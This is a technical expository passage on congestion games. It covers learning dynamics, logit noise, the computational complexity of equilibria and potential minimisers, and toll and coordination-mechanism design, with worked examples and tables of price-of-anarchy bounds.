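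*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) gives a learning rule for players who see only their own costs. If everyone uses it, play reaches an approximate equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of players, the number of resources and the accuracy required. The average cost of any player who uses the rule also approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

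Etesami obtains similar guarantees for congestion games whose resources change over time. The guarantees bound the average amount a player could gain by switching. Apart from logarithmic factors and fixed error terms, the bounds shrink over T rounds as T^(−1/4) if players hold their strategies fixed while they collect data, and as T^(−2/15) if they update after every observation. Halving the part that shrinks takes 16 times as many rounds in the first setting and about 180 times as many in the second, so the guarantees are useful in theory but would take a long time to benefit a commuter who makes one trip a day.

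Learning can converge even in games without an exact potential. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) points out that no-regret rules also reach equilibria in many such games, and examines how far a game can depart from having a potential before convergence fails.

### Noisy players who move one at a time

Players who take turns may still make mistakes. Blume introduced a model of such mistakes, now called logit dynamics. At each step, one randomly selected player chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the strategy's cost given what the others are doing. At β = 0, the choice is uniformly random. As β grows, the player becomes more likely to choose the lowest-cost strategy.

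When one player compares strategies, differences in cost equal differences in potential, so the probabilities are also proportional to e^(−βΦ). The long-run probability of a state s therefore has a simple form, known in physics as the Gibbs distribution:

π(s) = e^(−βΦ(s)) / Σ_t e^(−βΦ(t)),

where the sum runs over all states t. To check this, take two states s and t that differ only in player i's strategy. With n players, player i gets the next turn with probability 1/n. The probability of being in s and then moving to t is proportional to

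e^(−βΦ(s)) × (1/n) × e^(−βΦ(t)) / D,

where D is the sum of e^(−βΦ) over all of player i's strategies, with the others' choices fixed. Swapping s and t leaves the expression unchanged. In the long run, moves from s to t are therefore as frequent as moves from t to s, and the probabilities stay the same.

For the game in which each player chooses X or Y, the long-run probabilities at β = 1 are as follows.

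| State | Potential Φ | Total latency | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 6 | 10 | 81% |
| Both choose Y | 8 | 8 | 11% |
| Player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y | 9 | 13 | 4% |
| Player 1 chooses Y, player 2 chooses X | 9 | 13 | 4% |

The players spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the higher total latency, where both choose X, because X is the safer choice. X has a latency of 5 whatever the other player does, while Y has a latency of 4 if the other player also chooses Y and 8 otherwise. The players' average total latency is about 10.02, slightly more than the 10 at this equilibrium.

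As β grows, the probability that both choose X approaches 1. In general, the probability of a state relative to that of a potential minimiser is e^(−β × gap), where gap is the difference in their potentials. As the noise vanishes, only potential minimisers keep a positive probability. States that do so are called stochastically stable. Blume's original result concerned games with two players and two strategies. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) describes it as showing that play concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this equilibrium uses the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either one.

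This gives some support to Monderer and Shapley's suggestion that the potential might predict which equilibrium people reach, though only for people who make this kind of mistake.

### Whether noise improves the outcome

Asadpour and Saberi argued that a little noise can make congestion games perform better than the price of anarchy suggests. Their reasoning, as Mamageishvili and Penna (2015) explain in *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Load Balancing*, is that noisy players are most likely to be at equilibria that minimise the potential, so a game's other equilibria matter less. For affine latencies, considering only potential minimisers lowers the worst-case ratio from 2.5 to about 1.577.

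The three-player game with a price of anarchy of 2.5 fits this argument. Auletta and colleagues calculated that its average total latency under logit dynamics is 13.5 when players choose at random, less than the 15 of the bad equilibrium. The average falls to about 6.45 at β = 1 and approaches the optimum of 6 as β grows. In the game with strategies X and Y, however, noise leads players away from an optimal equilibrium. Asadpour and Saberi's argument is strongest as a comparison with the worst equilibrium, because the best equilibrium may not minimise the potential.

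In load balancing games, each player has a job of a certain weight and chooses one of m identical machines. A job's cost is the total weight on its machine, and the potential is the sum of the squared loads. Social cost in these results is the load of the busiest machine, not total latency. Mamageishvili and Penna proved that a potential minimiser's maximum load is at most 4/3 of the optimum, and that this ratio can come arbitrarily close to 7/6. The previous bounds were 3/2 and 19/18, respectively.

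A small case of their construction has four machines and eight jobs, with weights 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. Placing the job of weight 7 alone allows loads of 7, 9, 9 and 9. Pairing it with a job of weight 3 allows loads of 10, 8, 8 and 8. Both assignments have the minimum sum of squared loads, 292, but the maximum load is 9 in the first and 10 in the second. These bounds do not cover total latency. If each job's latency is multiplied by its weight, total latency is the sum of the squared loads, so every potential minimiser also minimises total latency.

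The case for noise also depends on players not revising at the same time. Consider the game where two drivers each take 10 minutes if they share a road. If they revise one at a time, then at β = 0.5 they share a road less than 1 per cent of the time, and this fraction approaches zero as β grows. If both revise in every round, they switch between sharing a road and using separate roads only when exactly one of them makes a mistake. The switch is equally likely in either direction, so in the long run they share a road half the time, however rare mistakes become.

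*The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) shows that in load balancing, if players revise independently, so that several may move at once, the maximum load in a stochastically stable state can be m times the optimum in the worst case. Ties between strategies are one way that simultaneous moves can lead to a high load. Suppose five jobs of weight 1 are on three machines, with loads of 2, 2 and 1. Each job on a fuller machine has a cost of 2, and would still have a cost of 2 if it moved alone to the third machine. If all four of these jobs move there at once, that machine has a load of 5, compared with an optimum of 2.

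This ratio describes the worst state that keeps a positive probability, not the average outcome. Penna also suggests that if each player revises rarely enough, play should resemble logit dynamics, because players seldom move at the same time. Asadpour and Saberi's conclusion is therefore more plausible for drivers who occasionally reconsider their routes than for drivers who all respond to the same traffic report.

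### Why settling can take exponentially long

The Gibbs distribution describes play only after enough revisions. In the game with two identical roads, the two states with one driver per road each have almost half the long-run probability. To get from one to the other, one driver must first make the mistake of joining the other's road, which adds 10 minutes to the trip. The probability of this at each revision is about e^(−10β). *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games* (Kleer, 2021) uses this game to show that the time needed to approach the Gibbs distribution can grow exponentially with β and with the extra travel time from sharing a road. The slow convergence is harmless here, because both states have the same total latency.

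In the game with strategies X and Y, the delay can help. Suppose both players start at the social optimum, where both choose Y. They leave it only if one of them makes a mistake that raises that player's cost by 1, which happens at a given revision with probability 1/(1 + e^β). At β = 1 this probability is 27 per cent, so they soon leave. At β = 10 they need about 44,000 revisions on average to reach the equilibrium where both choose X. The long-run probability of that equilibrium is then almost 1, but players who start at the optimum may stop playing before they reach it.

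Less noise therefore concentrates long-run play more tightly on potential minimisers, but play can take much longer to reach them. Auletta and colleagues proved that the time needed to approach the Gibbs distribution grows exponentially with β in two-player coordination games. In the three-player game above, this time stays below a constant that does not depend on β, because each player chooses their own two roads with probability at least 1/2 at every revision and so play does not get stuck for long.

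These times differ from the hitting time, which is how long play takes to first reach a particular set of states. Asadpour and Saberi showed that noisy players in certain congestion games have a polynomial hitting time for good states. Convergence to the Gibbs distribution can still be exponentially slow, because players can find one good state quickly but take very long to visit the others in the right proportions.

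Kleer shows that letting two random players sometimes exchange strategies can remove the delay, because drivers on identical roads can then swap places without ever sharing a road. For a class of simple networks in which all players have the same origin and destination, Kleer proves that the time with these exchanges grows roughly as the cube of the number of players and only logarithmically with β. But exchanges require two players to move together, so the result is more useful for sampling states on a computer than for predicting how independent drivers behave.

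## How hard it is to find an equilibrium, a potential minimiser and an optimum

Players who revise their routes one at a time may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. A planner who knows all the latencies and everyone's options could instead compute a state and recommend it. The planner might want any equilibrium (a local minimum of Φ), a potential minimiser (a global minimum) or a social optimum. In the four-driver game, a short table is enough to find all three. But a game with thirty drivers and two routes each has more than a billion states, and each additional driver doubles that number.

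Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many for which decades of work have produced none. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

Finding an equilibrium belongs to a different class of problems, PLS (polynomial local search). A problem is in PLS if one can efficiently produce a starting state, calculate the value of any state, and either find a better neighbouring state or confirm that there is none. In a congestion game, the value is Φ, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. Each step of the search is easy, but reaching an equilibrium may take an enormous number of steps. A PLS-complete problem is at least as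 hard as every other problem in PLS.

### Finding any equilibrium

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Their simplest construction starts from a problem in which each person joins a red or a blue team. Certain groups of three have a weight, which is added to the total penalty if all three join the same team. Finding a division into teams whose total penalty no single person can reduce by switching is PLS-complete.

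The puzzle becomes a congestion game if each group has a red resource and a blue one. A player who joins the red team uses the red resource of every group they belong to, and likewise for blue. Each resource has a latency of 0 for one or two users and w for three, so a group whose members all join the same team adds 0 + 0 + w to the potential. Φ is therefore the total penalty, and the equilibria are the divisions that solve the puzzle.

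The puzzle also works with pairs instead of groups of three. It is then equivalent to max cut, a standard problem about dividing a network in two. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) uses max cut to give shorter proofs. A pair's resource has latency w(k − 1), and as shown earlier, such latencies make Φ half the total latency in every state. So finding a local minimum can be PLS-complete even when the potential and the total latency have the same minimisers.

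Fabrikant and colleagues also covered road networks whose users have different origins and destinations, and games in which all players have the same list of strategies. For the second case, they add a new resource to all of a player's strategies, a different one for each player, with zero cost for one user and a very high cost for two. They let everyone choose from the combined list. At equilibrium, exactly one player uses a strategy from each of the original lists, so finding an equilibrium is as hard in the new game as in the old one.

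The same constructions produce games with starting states from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. If latencies are whole numbers, each move lowers Φ by at least 1, so the starting value of Φ limits the number of moves. But a latency of 10²⁰ takes only 21 digits to write down and leaves room for 10²⁰ moves. Giannakopoulos (2023) points out in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* that the existence of these sequences does not depend on any unproved assumption. PLS-completeness, by contrast, rules out an efficient algorithm only if some problem in PLS has none.

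If each of n players uses a single one of m resources, play stops after at most n²m improving moves, however large the latencies are. To show this, we can list all nm latencies c_e(k) in increasing order and replace each with its position in the list. A player who moves to a lower latency also moves to a lower position, so each move reduces the potential calculated from positions by at least 1. That potential is a sum of n positions, each at most nm, so it never exceeds n²m.

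The argument can fail when a player trades one resource for two. If the latencies 4, 5 and 10 have positions 1, 2 and 3, a switch from 10 to 4 + 5 saves a minute but leaves the sum of positions unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues proved that best-response dynamics converge quickly when players can reach their best reply by exchanging single resources, as when each player builds a tree that connects all the points of a network. They also showed that no weaker condition on the individual players' strategies guarantees fast convergence. Even so, finding the equilibrium with the lowest total latency is NP-hard in some of these tree-building games, with latencies that first fall and then rise with load.

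Finding an equilibrium is still hard when players can randomise. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium, randomised or not, of a road network is CLS-complete even if every latency is proportional to load. CLS contains the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class associated with randomised equilibria of arbitrary games. Babichenko and Rubinstein had already proved CLS-completeness for congestion games in general, but their construction did not produce road networks. The theorem is compatible with the learning rule of Dadi and colleagues, because that rule reaches only an approximate equilibrium and needs more rounds for greater accuracy.

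### Approximate equilibria and perturbed latencies

A state is an α-approximate equilibrium if no player who switches alone can cut their cost by more than a factor of α. With α = 1.1, drivers ignore any alternative that would save them less than about 9 per cent. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) that finding such a state is still PLS-complete in general, however large the constant α.

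Their result allows latencies that rise very steeply. For affine latencies with non-negative coefficients, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for any α above 2. The algorithm sorts players into blocks by the cost each would have if alone in the game, and processes the blocks from highest cost to lowest. In each phase, players in the current block move only if they can cut their cost by a factor of slightly more than 2, while players in the next block move for almost any gain. The current block then stays fixed, and later moves hardly affect it because players in later blocks have much smaller costs.

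The factor of 2 arises because, as Caragiannis and colleagues show, every exact equilibrium with these latencies has at most twice the minimum potential. The three-player game with a price of anarchy of 2.5 attains this ratio, with a potential of 12 at the equilibrium and a minimum of 6. For polynomial latencies of degree d, the algorithm's guarantee grows to d^O(d), roughly d raised to a multiple of d. If affine latencies may have negative constants, the problem is again PLS-complete for every fixed α.

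Giannakopoulos showed that the hard games are also fragile. Scale all latencies to lie between 0 and 1, and then add independent random noise to each of them. Let φ be the highest probability density that any latency can have, so that noise spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 gives φ = 100. If players move only when they can cut their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε, they reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium after an expected number of moves that is at most proportional to

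φn²m³/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for any starting state and any order of moves. The exponentially long sequences therefore require finely tuned latencies, which measured travel times are unlikely to have. For exact equilibria, the evidence is weaker. In *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022), Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos obtained a similar guarantee, but only for a restricted class of games.

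### Minimising the potential as a flow problem

If all players travel from the same origin to the same destination and latencies never fall with load, a planner can find a potential minimiser efficiently. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel copies, where n is the number of players. Each copy can carry one unit of traffic, and the copies have costs c(1), c(2), ..., c(n). The planner then looks for the lowest-cost way to send n units through the new network. This is a min-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms have long existed.

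In the four-driver game, road A becomes four copies that cost 9 each, and road B becomes four copies that cost 2, 4, 6 and 8. The four lowest-cost copies are all on road B, and their total cost is 20, the minimum of Φ. In any network, a minimum-cost flow uses the copies of a road in order of cost, so a road with k units costs c(1) + ... + c(k), which is its contribution to the potential. Because the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow consists of whole units, each of which follows one route. The players all make the same trip, so any player can take any of these routes. If their trips differ, the planner must track which player each unit belongs to, and the method no longer applies in general.

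The same method finds a social optimum if the cost of each copy is its marginal latency instead. In the four-driver game, the four lowest costs are then 2, 6, 9 and 9, which add up to the optimal total of 26. But a road's marginal latencies must not fall as its load grows. Suppose a road takes 1 minute for one driver and 10 minutes for two or more. Its marginal latencies are 1, 19 and then 10, so the minimum-cost flow might use the third copy without the second, which corresponds to no real load. Minimising the potential avoids this problem because the copies then cost 1, 10 and 10, which don't fall.

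A computer can therefore efficiently find the lowest potential in a network where the players themselves may take very long to reach even a local minimum. Ackermann and colleagues showed that even when everyone makes the same trip, every sequence of best responses from some starting states is exponentially long. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) extends the efficient computation to perfect equilibria, a stricter kind that remains plausible when every player has a small chance of making a mistake.

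### How many resources a strategy contains

Bilò and colleagues classified the problem of minimising Φ by the largest number of resources in a strategy and by whether all players can choose from the same strategies. Their classification applies when latencies never fall with load.

| Most resources in any strategy | Same strategies for all players | Different strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient | Efficient |
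| 2 | Efficient | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The pattern arises because matching things in pairs is easy, while matching them in threes is a classic NP-hard problem. Each resource can be treated as n numbered places with costs c(1), c(2) and so on. If each player uses one resource, minimising the potential means pairing players with places at the lowest total cost. If each player uses two resources and all have the same options, the players are interchangeable, so the problem is to choose n separate pairs of places. But if their options differ, each player has to be matched with two particular places, which makes a group of three. If each player uses three resources, the places alone form groups of three, even when all players have the same options.

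Bilò and colleagues prove that minimising the potential is NP-hard when each strategy has three resources. Their game has 3q resources, each with latency equal to the number of players using it, and q players who all choose from the same list of strategies. The potential is 3q if no two players share a resource, and higher otherwise. Its minimum is therefore 3q exactly when the list contains q strategies that together cover every resource exactly once, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Total latency is also 3q exactly when no two players share a resource, so finding a social optimum is NP-hard too.

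The whole table also applies to total latency if marginal latencies never fall, as with polynomials that have non-negative coefficients. The only change needed is to set the cost of each place to the corresponding marginal latency. For these games, the classification is therefore the same for both minimisers.

When latencies fall with load, as when users split a fixed cost, minimising the potential is generally harder. If all players have the same strategies, the potential is lowest when they all choose the same one, so the planner can try each in turn. If their strategies differ, the problem is NP-hard even when each player has just two strategies, each a single resource. For games with one resource per strategy, Bilò and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a solution with potential at most H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n times the minimum, and prove that no efficient algorithm can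 guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

The classification covers only global minima. Bilò and colleagues leave open whether one can efficiently find an equilibrium when latencies are non-decreasing and either players have different strategy sets with two resources per strategy, or all players share the same strategy set with three resources per strategy.

### The threshold for total latency

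When a problem is NP-hard, an efficient algorithm may still come within a certain factor of the minimum. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, determined the best factor for total latency. If every resource has latency c, and marginal latencies never fall, the factor is the largest value over whole numbers x of

E[P c(P)] / (x c(x)),

where P is a random load with a Poisson distribution and mean x. Such a load arises when many people each choose a resource independently with a small probability. Paccagnan and Gairing construct games in which the players either coordinate, with x users on each resource, or end up with loads that look random. It is NP-hard to tell whether a game allows the coordinated state, and the formula is the ratio of the two total latencies.

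For latency k, the worst case is x = 1. A coordinated resource then contributes 1 to total latency, while a resource with a random load contributes P², or 2 on average. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. For latency k^d, the factor is the average of P^(d+1), which is 5 for quadratic and 15 for cubic latencies. These factors are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups.

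Paccagnan and Gairing also gave an efficient algorithm that comes as close to these factors as desired. It first solves an easier problem in which players may split between strategies and each resource's cost is averaged over a Poisson-distributed load. The solution determines a set of tolls under which every equilibrium is within the required factor of the optimum. A pure equilibrium may be hard to find, so the algorithm can instead simulate players who learn under these tolls and keep the best state they visit. So a planner who controls every player but has limited computing time cannot guarantee a better factor than the right tolls guarantee with selfish players.

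The factor is much smaller for typical roads than in the worst case. For affine latencies ak + b, it is at most 1 + q, where q is the largest share of a lone user's latency that comes from the term a. If every road takes 9 minutes plus 1 minute per user, q is 0.1 and the factor is at most 1.1. Paccagnan and Gairing find factors close to 1 for standard test networks, including a model of Sioux Falls in South Dakota.

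*The Complexity of Optimizing Atomic Congestion* (2023) shows that minimising total latency exactly remains highly intractable even on extremely simple networks. The difficulty depends on how many roads one would have to cut to separate the network into parts, not on how many junctions one would have to remove.

### Comparing the factors

Bilò and colleagues applied the same algorithm to the potential, using the averaged latencies described earlier. A resource with latency k and random load P then contributes 1 + 2 + ... + P = P(P + 1)/2, which averages 1.5 instead of 2. The factors for the potential are also the best possible for efficient algorithms. The last column of the table gives the bound on total latency that follows from the factor for the potential and SC ≤ (d + 1)Φ.

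| Degree d | Best factor for the potential | Best factor for total latency | Total latency bound from approximating the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 15 | 27 |

The potential has lower approximation factors than total latency because it omits part of the delay from crowding, so a badly coordinated state is less bad when measured by the potential. The lower factors do not mean that a potential minimiser is easier to find than a social optimum, because the two factors measure different quantities and finding either state exactly is NP-hard. A planner who cares about total latency gets a better guarantee by approximating it directly than by approximating the potential.

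A state with nearly minimal potential may not be close to an equilibrium. In the earlier game with ten drivers, when they all share one road, the potential is only 29 per cent above its minimum of 42.5. Yet any driver could nearly halve their travel time by switching roads, and the total latency is more than twice the optimal 47.5. Bilò and colleagues suggest making improving moves from a state with low potential. This limits the potential of the final equilibrium but not the number of moves needed to reach it.

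With affine latencies, the total latency of an exact potential minimiser is at most 1.577 times the optimum. Approximating the optimum within a factor below 2 is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm that always found an exact minimiser would also solve NP-hard problems. An arbitrary equilibrium is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 2.5, so this hardness result does not rule out an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium.

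## Tolls that make the potential equal total latency

A planner who has found a social optimum still has to get selfish players to stay there. Tolls can help because they change the costs that players compare, which also changes the potential.

### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose every driver values a minute equally, so that we can measure tolls in minutes. The marginal-cost toll charges each of the k users of resource e

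τ_e(k) = (k − 1)[c_e(k) − c_e(k − 1)],

which is the delay that one user causes the other k − 1. A user's latency and toll then add up to the marginal latency, k c_e(k) − (k − 1)c_e(k − 1). As shown earlier, the marginal latencies of a resource's n users telescope to n c_e(n), so the potential of the tolled game is the total latency of the original game.

In the four-driver game, road A needs no toll because its latency is constant. The tolls on road B are as follows.

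| Drivers on B (k) | Time on B | Toll on B | Time plus toll on B | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 32 |

If everyone starts on road A, the first driver to move saves 7 minutes and the second saves 3, and total latency falls by the same amounts. The moves then stop at the optimum. If everyone starts on road B, two drivers leave and the result is the same.

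Total latency here excludes toll payments. Chandan and colleagues use the same convention, though they note that some researchers count taxes as a social cost. Payments are usually left out because they transfer money between people rather than waste time, as delays do. Tolls can still leave some drivers worse off. At the tolled equilibrium, the two drivers on road A take 9 minutes, up from 8 without tolls. The two on road B take 4 minutes and pay 2 each. If the authority divides the revenue of 4 equally among all four drivers, the net costs are 8 on road A and 5 on road B, so nobody is worse off than before the toll. The refund does not affect route choice because it is the same on both roads.

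Any flat toll between 3 and 5 minutes on road B would also keep two drivers on each road, but to choose one the planner would need to know how long road A takes. If road A were improved to take 5 minutes, the optimum would have one driver on road B. A flat toll of 4 minutes would then keep everyone off B, since even a lone user's travel time plus toll would be 6 minutes. The marginal-cost toll would still produce the optimum, because travel time plus toll would be 2 minutes for a first user and 6 for a second.

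### Equilibria that the toll does not remove

In the game where each player chooses X or Y, the toll makes the optimum the potential minimiser, but both players choosing X is still an equilibrium. If one player switched alone, total latency would rise from 10 to 13, and the toll would charge that player for the increase. Total latency would fall only if both players switched together.

The toll does help if players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Under the logit dynamics described earlier, with β = 1, it raises the long-run probability of the optimum from 11 to 87 per cent and lowers average total latency from about 10.02 to 8.29.

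Marginal-cost tolls can also create a bad equilibrium that the original game did not have. Paccagnan and colleagues give an example with two drivers, where a road takes k minutes when k drivers use it. The worst equilibrium has a total latency of 2 without tolls and 6 with them.

The following network has these totals. Each driver can take their own direct road to the destination, or a detour over two connecting roads that nobody else uses and then the other driver's direct road. If both drivers take the detour, each is alone on three roads and takes 3 minutes. A driver who switched to their own direct road would share it with the other driver and take 2 minutes. Without tolls, switching would save a minute, and the only equilibrium has both drivers on their own direct roads. With tolls, the driver who switched would also pay the equivalent of 1 minute for delaying the other, bringing the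 cost to 3, and would gain nothing.

This equilibrium depends on a tie, but a slight change makes it strict. If each connecting road takes 0.95k minutes, a detour takes 2.9 minutes and returning takes 3. Both drivers then strictly prefer to stay on their detours, and the total latency is 2.9 times the optimum.

With affine latencies, the ratio can never exceed 3. Let x be a resource's load at a tolled equilibrium and y its load at the optimum. A resource with latency ak + b has marginal latency a(2k − 1) + b, so the equilibrium condition, added up over the players, gives

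Σ x[a(2x − 1) + b] ≤ Σ y[a(2x + 1) + b].

Rearranging to leave the original total latency on the left gives

SC(x) ≤ Σ [a(2xy + y − x² + x) + by].

The expression multiplied by a is at most 3y², because

3y² − (2xy + y − x² + x) = (x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1),

and the product of two consecutive whole numbers is never negative. Hence SC(x) ≤ 3SC(y). The price of anarchy with marginal-cost tolls is therefore exactly 3, which is worse than the 2.5 without tolls.

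### Why the same toll works for divisible traffic

In a non-atomic game, the toll on a road with load x is x c′(x), and every tolled equilibrium is optimal if latencies and marginal latencies never fall with load. The detour network shows why divisibility matters. Suppose each driver becomes one unit of divisible traffic, and all of it takes the detours. Each road has a load of 1 and costs 2 with the toll, so a detour costs 6 and a direct road costs 2. Traffic immediately starts returning to the direct roads, because a small amount barely changes the load there, whereas a whole driver would double it.

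Every equilibrium of a non-atomic game minimises the potential, which the toll has made equal to total latency, so every equilibrium also minimises total latency. In an atomic game, however, there may be no states between a bad equilibrium and the optimum that improve on the equilibrium, as with X and Y.

Marginal-cost tolls can work about as well in large atomic games as in non-atomic ones. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a result by Meir and Parkes that these tolls become optimal as the number of players grows on a fixed network. The price of anarchy of 3 is a worst case over all networks, including small ones and ones that change as players are added.

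### Tolls designed for the worst equilibrium

A planner who mainly wants to avoid bad equilibria can choose other tolls. A toll rule is local if it sets each resource's toll using only that resource's latency function and, in some cases, its current load. Paccagnan and colleagues computed the local tolls with the lowest price of anarchy and compared them with other schemes for polynomial latencies.

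| Degree d | No tolls | Marginal-cost tolls | Best constant local tolls | Best local tolls | Tolls based on the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

The tolls in the last column may depend on every resource and every player's options. The values in that column equal the limits that Paccagnan and Gairing proved for efficient algorithms. Local tolls come close to these limits with much less information, and they do not need updating when drivers change their destinations.

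To find the best local toll, Paccagnan and colleagues use a linear program whose variables are the tolled costs at each load. Each possible combination of equilibrium and optimal loads adds a linear constraint, and the solution gives the costs with the best guarantee. They prove that a planner can solve this program separately for each power of k, then add the resulting tolls, weighted by the coefficients of the latency function.

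For a road with latency k, their formula gives tolls of about 1.01, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.19 minutes for one, two, three and four users, if constant-latency roads remain free. The marginal-cost tolls are 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes. The best local toll is almost flat at low loads, which helps explain why a constant toll does nearly as well for affine latencies. It also charges lone users, so it discourages routes that use many congestible roads. In the detour network, a driver's latency plus tolls would total about 6.04 minutes on the detour and about 3.02 after returning to the direct road, so both drivers would return.

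### The cost of protecting against the worst equilibrium

The local toll that performs best in the worst case can fail to produce an optimum that marginal-cost tolls would produce. In the four-driver game, this toll is about 2.12 minutes on road B when three drivers use it. The third driver's cost is about 8.12 minutes, which is less than the 9 minutes on road A. Three drivers therefore use road B, and the total latency is 27 minutes instead of the optimal 26.

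The loss can be much larger. Suppose six drivers can all use a main road with latency k, and each also has a private road with latency 3.76k. Without tolls, three drivers use the main road and the total latency is 20.28. At the optimum, two use it and the total is 19.04. Under the best local toll, latency plus toll on a private road with its one user is about 7.57 (3.76 minutes of travel plus a toll of 3.81). On the main road, the sum is about 7.55 even when all six drivers use it. The only equilibrium therefore has everyone on the main road, with a total latency of 36.

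Chandan and colleagues use games of this form to prove that, for convex, non-decreasing latencies, the price of stability equals the price of anarchy under the local toll that minimises the price of anarchy. For affine latencies, this toll lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012 but raises the price of stability from 1.577 to 2.012. Marginal-cost tolls give a price of stability of 1 but a price of anarchy of 3.

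Tolls between these extremes can improve both the price of anarchy and the price of stability compared with no tolls. Chandan and colleagues show that, for affine latencies, some local toll keeps the price of anarchy at 2.5 while lowering the price of stability to at most 1.418. Another lowers the price of anarchy to at most 2.381 while keeping the price of stability at or below 1.577. For polynomials of degree four, a planner can reduce the price of anarchy from about 268 to 89 without worsening the price of stability.

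These pairs of numbers can exaggerate the trouble in a single game, because the two worst cases may come from different games. For affine games without tolls, Chandan and colleagues prove that

price of stability ≤ 13/3 − (4/3) × price of anarchy.

A game whose price of anarchy is 2.5 must therefore have an optimal equilibrium, as the three-player game described earlier does. The trade-off between tolls still exists, though. Under the toll that minimises the price of anarchy, a single game can have both worst-case values of 2.012.

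### Raising latencies with a predicted demand

Some planners cannot charge money but can slow traffic, for instance with signals or lower speed limits. A coordination mechanism changes the latency functions to encourage better equilibria. Any added delay counts towards total latency, because nobody can refund lost time. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, the 2026 paper by Christodoulou and colleagues, gives a mechanism for a planner who has a possibly wrong prediction of the demand, meaning which players will take part and which strategies they will have.

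The mechanism leaves each resource's latency unchanged up to a predicted load and raises it above that load. If the prediction is right and players choose the intended state, they never experience the added delay. The planner sets a confidence parameter β, unrelated to the β in logit dynamics. For an affine latency ak + b, the raised latency is

h(k) = ak + b + (β − 1)a(k − 1), with β between 1 and 2.

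At β = 1, the raised latency equals the original latency. At β = 2, it equals the marginal latency, so the planner threatens drivers with a delay equal to the marginal-cost toll. For polynomial latencies of degree d, the raised latency equals the marginal latency at β = d + 1.

To choose the thresholds, the planner takes the predicted demand and finds a state that minimises Φ^h, the Rosenthal potential calculated with h instead of c. Each resource's threshold is its load in this state.

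Φ^h is an approximate potential for the original game. At its minimiser, no player can lower their cost under h by switching. Because c ≤ h ≤ βc at every load, each player's original cost is then at most β times what it would be after a switch, so the minimiser is a β-approximate equilibrium of the original game. The mechanism makes it an exact equilibrium because a player who switches pushes the new resource's load above the threshold and faces h, while a player who stays still faces c.

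In the four-driver game with β = 2 and a correct prediction, road B has a threshold of two drivers. It takes 2 minutes with one driver, 4 with two, 10 with three and 14 with four. The equilibrium is the optimum, with a total latency of 26 and no tolls or added delay. If the planner had expected only one driver but four arrived, the threshold would be one, and road B would take 6 minutes with two users. Two drivers would use road B, and the total would be 30, including 4 minutes of delay added by the mechanism. This is still lower than the original equilibrium's total of 32.

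Christodoulou and colleagues prove two guarantees for β between 2(d + 1)/(d + 3) and d + 1. If the prediction is right, the intended equilibrium has at most (d + 1)/β times the optimal total latency. However wrong the prediction is, every potential minimiser of the modified game has total latency, including the added delay, of at most β(d + 1) times the optimum. A larger β, which reflects more confidence in the prediction, improves the first guarantee and worsens the second. With quadratic latencies (d = 2), for example, β = 1.5 gives factors of 2 and 4.5, while β = 3 gives 1 and 9.

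The second guarantee comes from the potential-function method. Let SC′ and Φ′ be the total latency and potential with the modified latencies, s a minimiser of Φ′ and o an optimum of the original game. The proof shows that in every state SC′ ≤ β(d + 1)Φ′ and Φ′ ≤ SC, so

SC′(s) ≤ β(d + 1)Φ′(s) ≤ β(d + 1)Φ′(o) ≤ β(d + 1)SC(o).

Equilibria that do not minimise the potential may be worse. For affine latencies at β = 2, the bound is 4 for potential minimisers and 6.25 for all equilibria.

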